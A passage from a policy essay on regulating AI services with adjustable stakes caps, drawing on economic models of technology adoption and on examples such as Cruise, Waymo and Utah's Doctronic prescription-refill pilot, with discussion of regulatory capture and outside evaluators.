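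The result is a strong argument for an adjustable cap over a tax or a fixed limit, but it relies on the demanding assumptions that the regulator can measure expansion accurately, enforce the limit and interpret its own evidence well. The policy gives the best result in the worst case, but needn't give the best result on average. Because the model treats expansion as irreversible, it is also of little use for decisions about demotion. California could take Cruise's cars off the road within a day, though it couldn't undo an injury. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't settle where the limit should be or who should set it.

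Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, examine how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. Some industries may be unable to stop using it afterwards. In simplified form, an industry should adopt the technology only if:

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, η is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and L is the long-run loss from being stuck. In their example, μ, λ and η start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so the yearly gain has to exceed 0.5% of L.

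Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so adoption should start slowly and usually speed up later. At the example's rate of learning, it takes about 16 years to halve μ from 20% to 10%. Halving the chance of being stuck has the same immediate effect on the rule. A regulator may therefore gain more by making an AI service's decisions easier to reverse than by collecting many years of clean results.

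With the paper's chosen figures, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage. This holds only where the damage would exceed the technology's benefits. In industries with smaller possible damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

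Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a policy much like a stakes cap, in which industries with low potential damage can adopt the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is better than leaving firms alone whenever firms ignore part of the harm they cause. However, they assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries use the technology, so a pilot contains harm but produces no extra evidence. Their model therefore supports starting with low stakes, but not the claim that low-stakes work shows when the stakes can be raised. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's models, use does generate evidence, but they simply assume that this evidence is relevant to the next step.

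### The cost of waiting

A limit that is too low also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in the same areas. If a cap had prevented 10 million of those miles and people had driven them instead, there would have been about 31 more injury crashes. The public would have been unlikely to blame the regulator for those crashes, but it knew which agencies had licensed Cruise.

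Limits can also stay in place because nobody has to reconsider them. The £10,000 limit on small claims has not changed since 2013 and would need to be about £14,000 today to keep up with prices. It has therefore fallen by more than a quarter in real terms, although nobody decided to lower it.

Planning such reviews in advance is usually called *adaptive regulation*. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends it as the default for new technologies, because regulators begin with little information and the technology keeps changing. Utah's 12-month expiry dates protect the public from a forgotten pilot, but patients may lose a useful service if the office is slow. For a service with a good record, the regulator could instead be required to publish a decision by a fixed date. The service would continue under its current limit until the regulator decided, even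 if the decision was late.

### Pressure to expand

Firms that invest in an AI service usually intend to grow beyond its first limit. General Motors spent more than US$10 billion on Cruise and could not have recovered that from 30 cars working at night. Doctronic called prescription refills an ideal starting point in its proposal to Utah, and said its AI could potentially handle a significant share of routine care. This is not improper, but the regulator should expect firms to ask to expand when their finances require it, whether or not the evidence is ready.

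Users' dependence on a service also adds to the pressure. Once thousands of patients rely on it to renew their prescriptions, and local clinics have cut the staff who used to do this, suspending the service can itself cause harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, η has risen. A regulator can keep withdrawal practical by requiring the firm to maintain a working alternative, such as doctors on call, while the service grows.

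Regulators may also want a pilot to succeed. Utah's AI office must foster innovation as well as protect the public. The Utah Department of Commerce, which contains the offices that supervise the Doctronic pilot, promoted the pilot as groundbreaking when the state announced it. A fair test must be able to disprove a concept as well as prove it, but Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reported that the state intended to gather data to prove the concept and eventually present them to legislators.

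This doesn't show that Utah has judged any pilot dishonestly. The office kept Doctronic under full review for months and tightened its rule for advancing. But Koh and Sanguanmoo cite criticism that financial regulators became "cheerleaders and sponsors" for firms in their sandboxes. They treat this support as a hidden subsidy, which weakens a firm's reasons to stop when it learns something bad. Doctronic's agreement limits one form of this support by barring the company from mentioning it in advertising without the office's approval.

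The United States has separated promotion from regulation before. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1996, after a fatal crash, it removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's main duties. Utah has moved partway in this direction. Stevens (2026) reported in October, in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, that the state was bringing in outside evaluators. But the AI office still approves the evaluators of new proposals. It would be safer for the Medical Licensing Board or the state auditor to choose them, and for the state to publish each pilot's case counts and failures before deciding whether to raise that pilot's limit.
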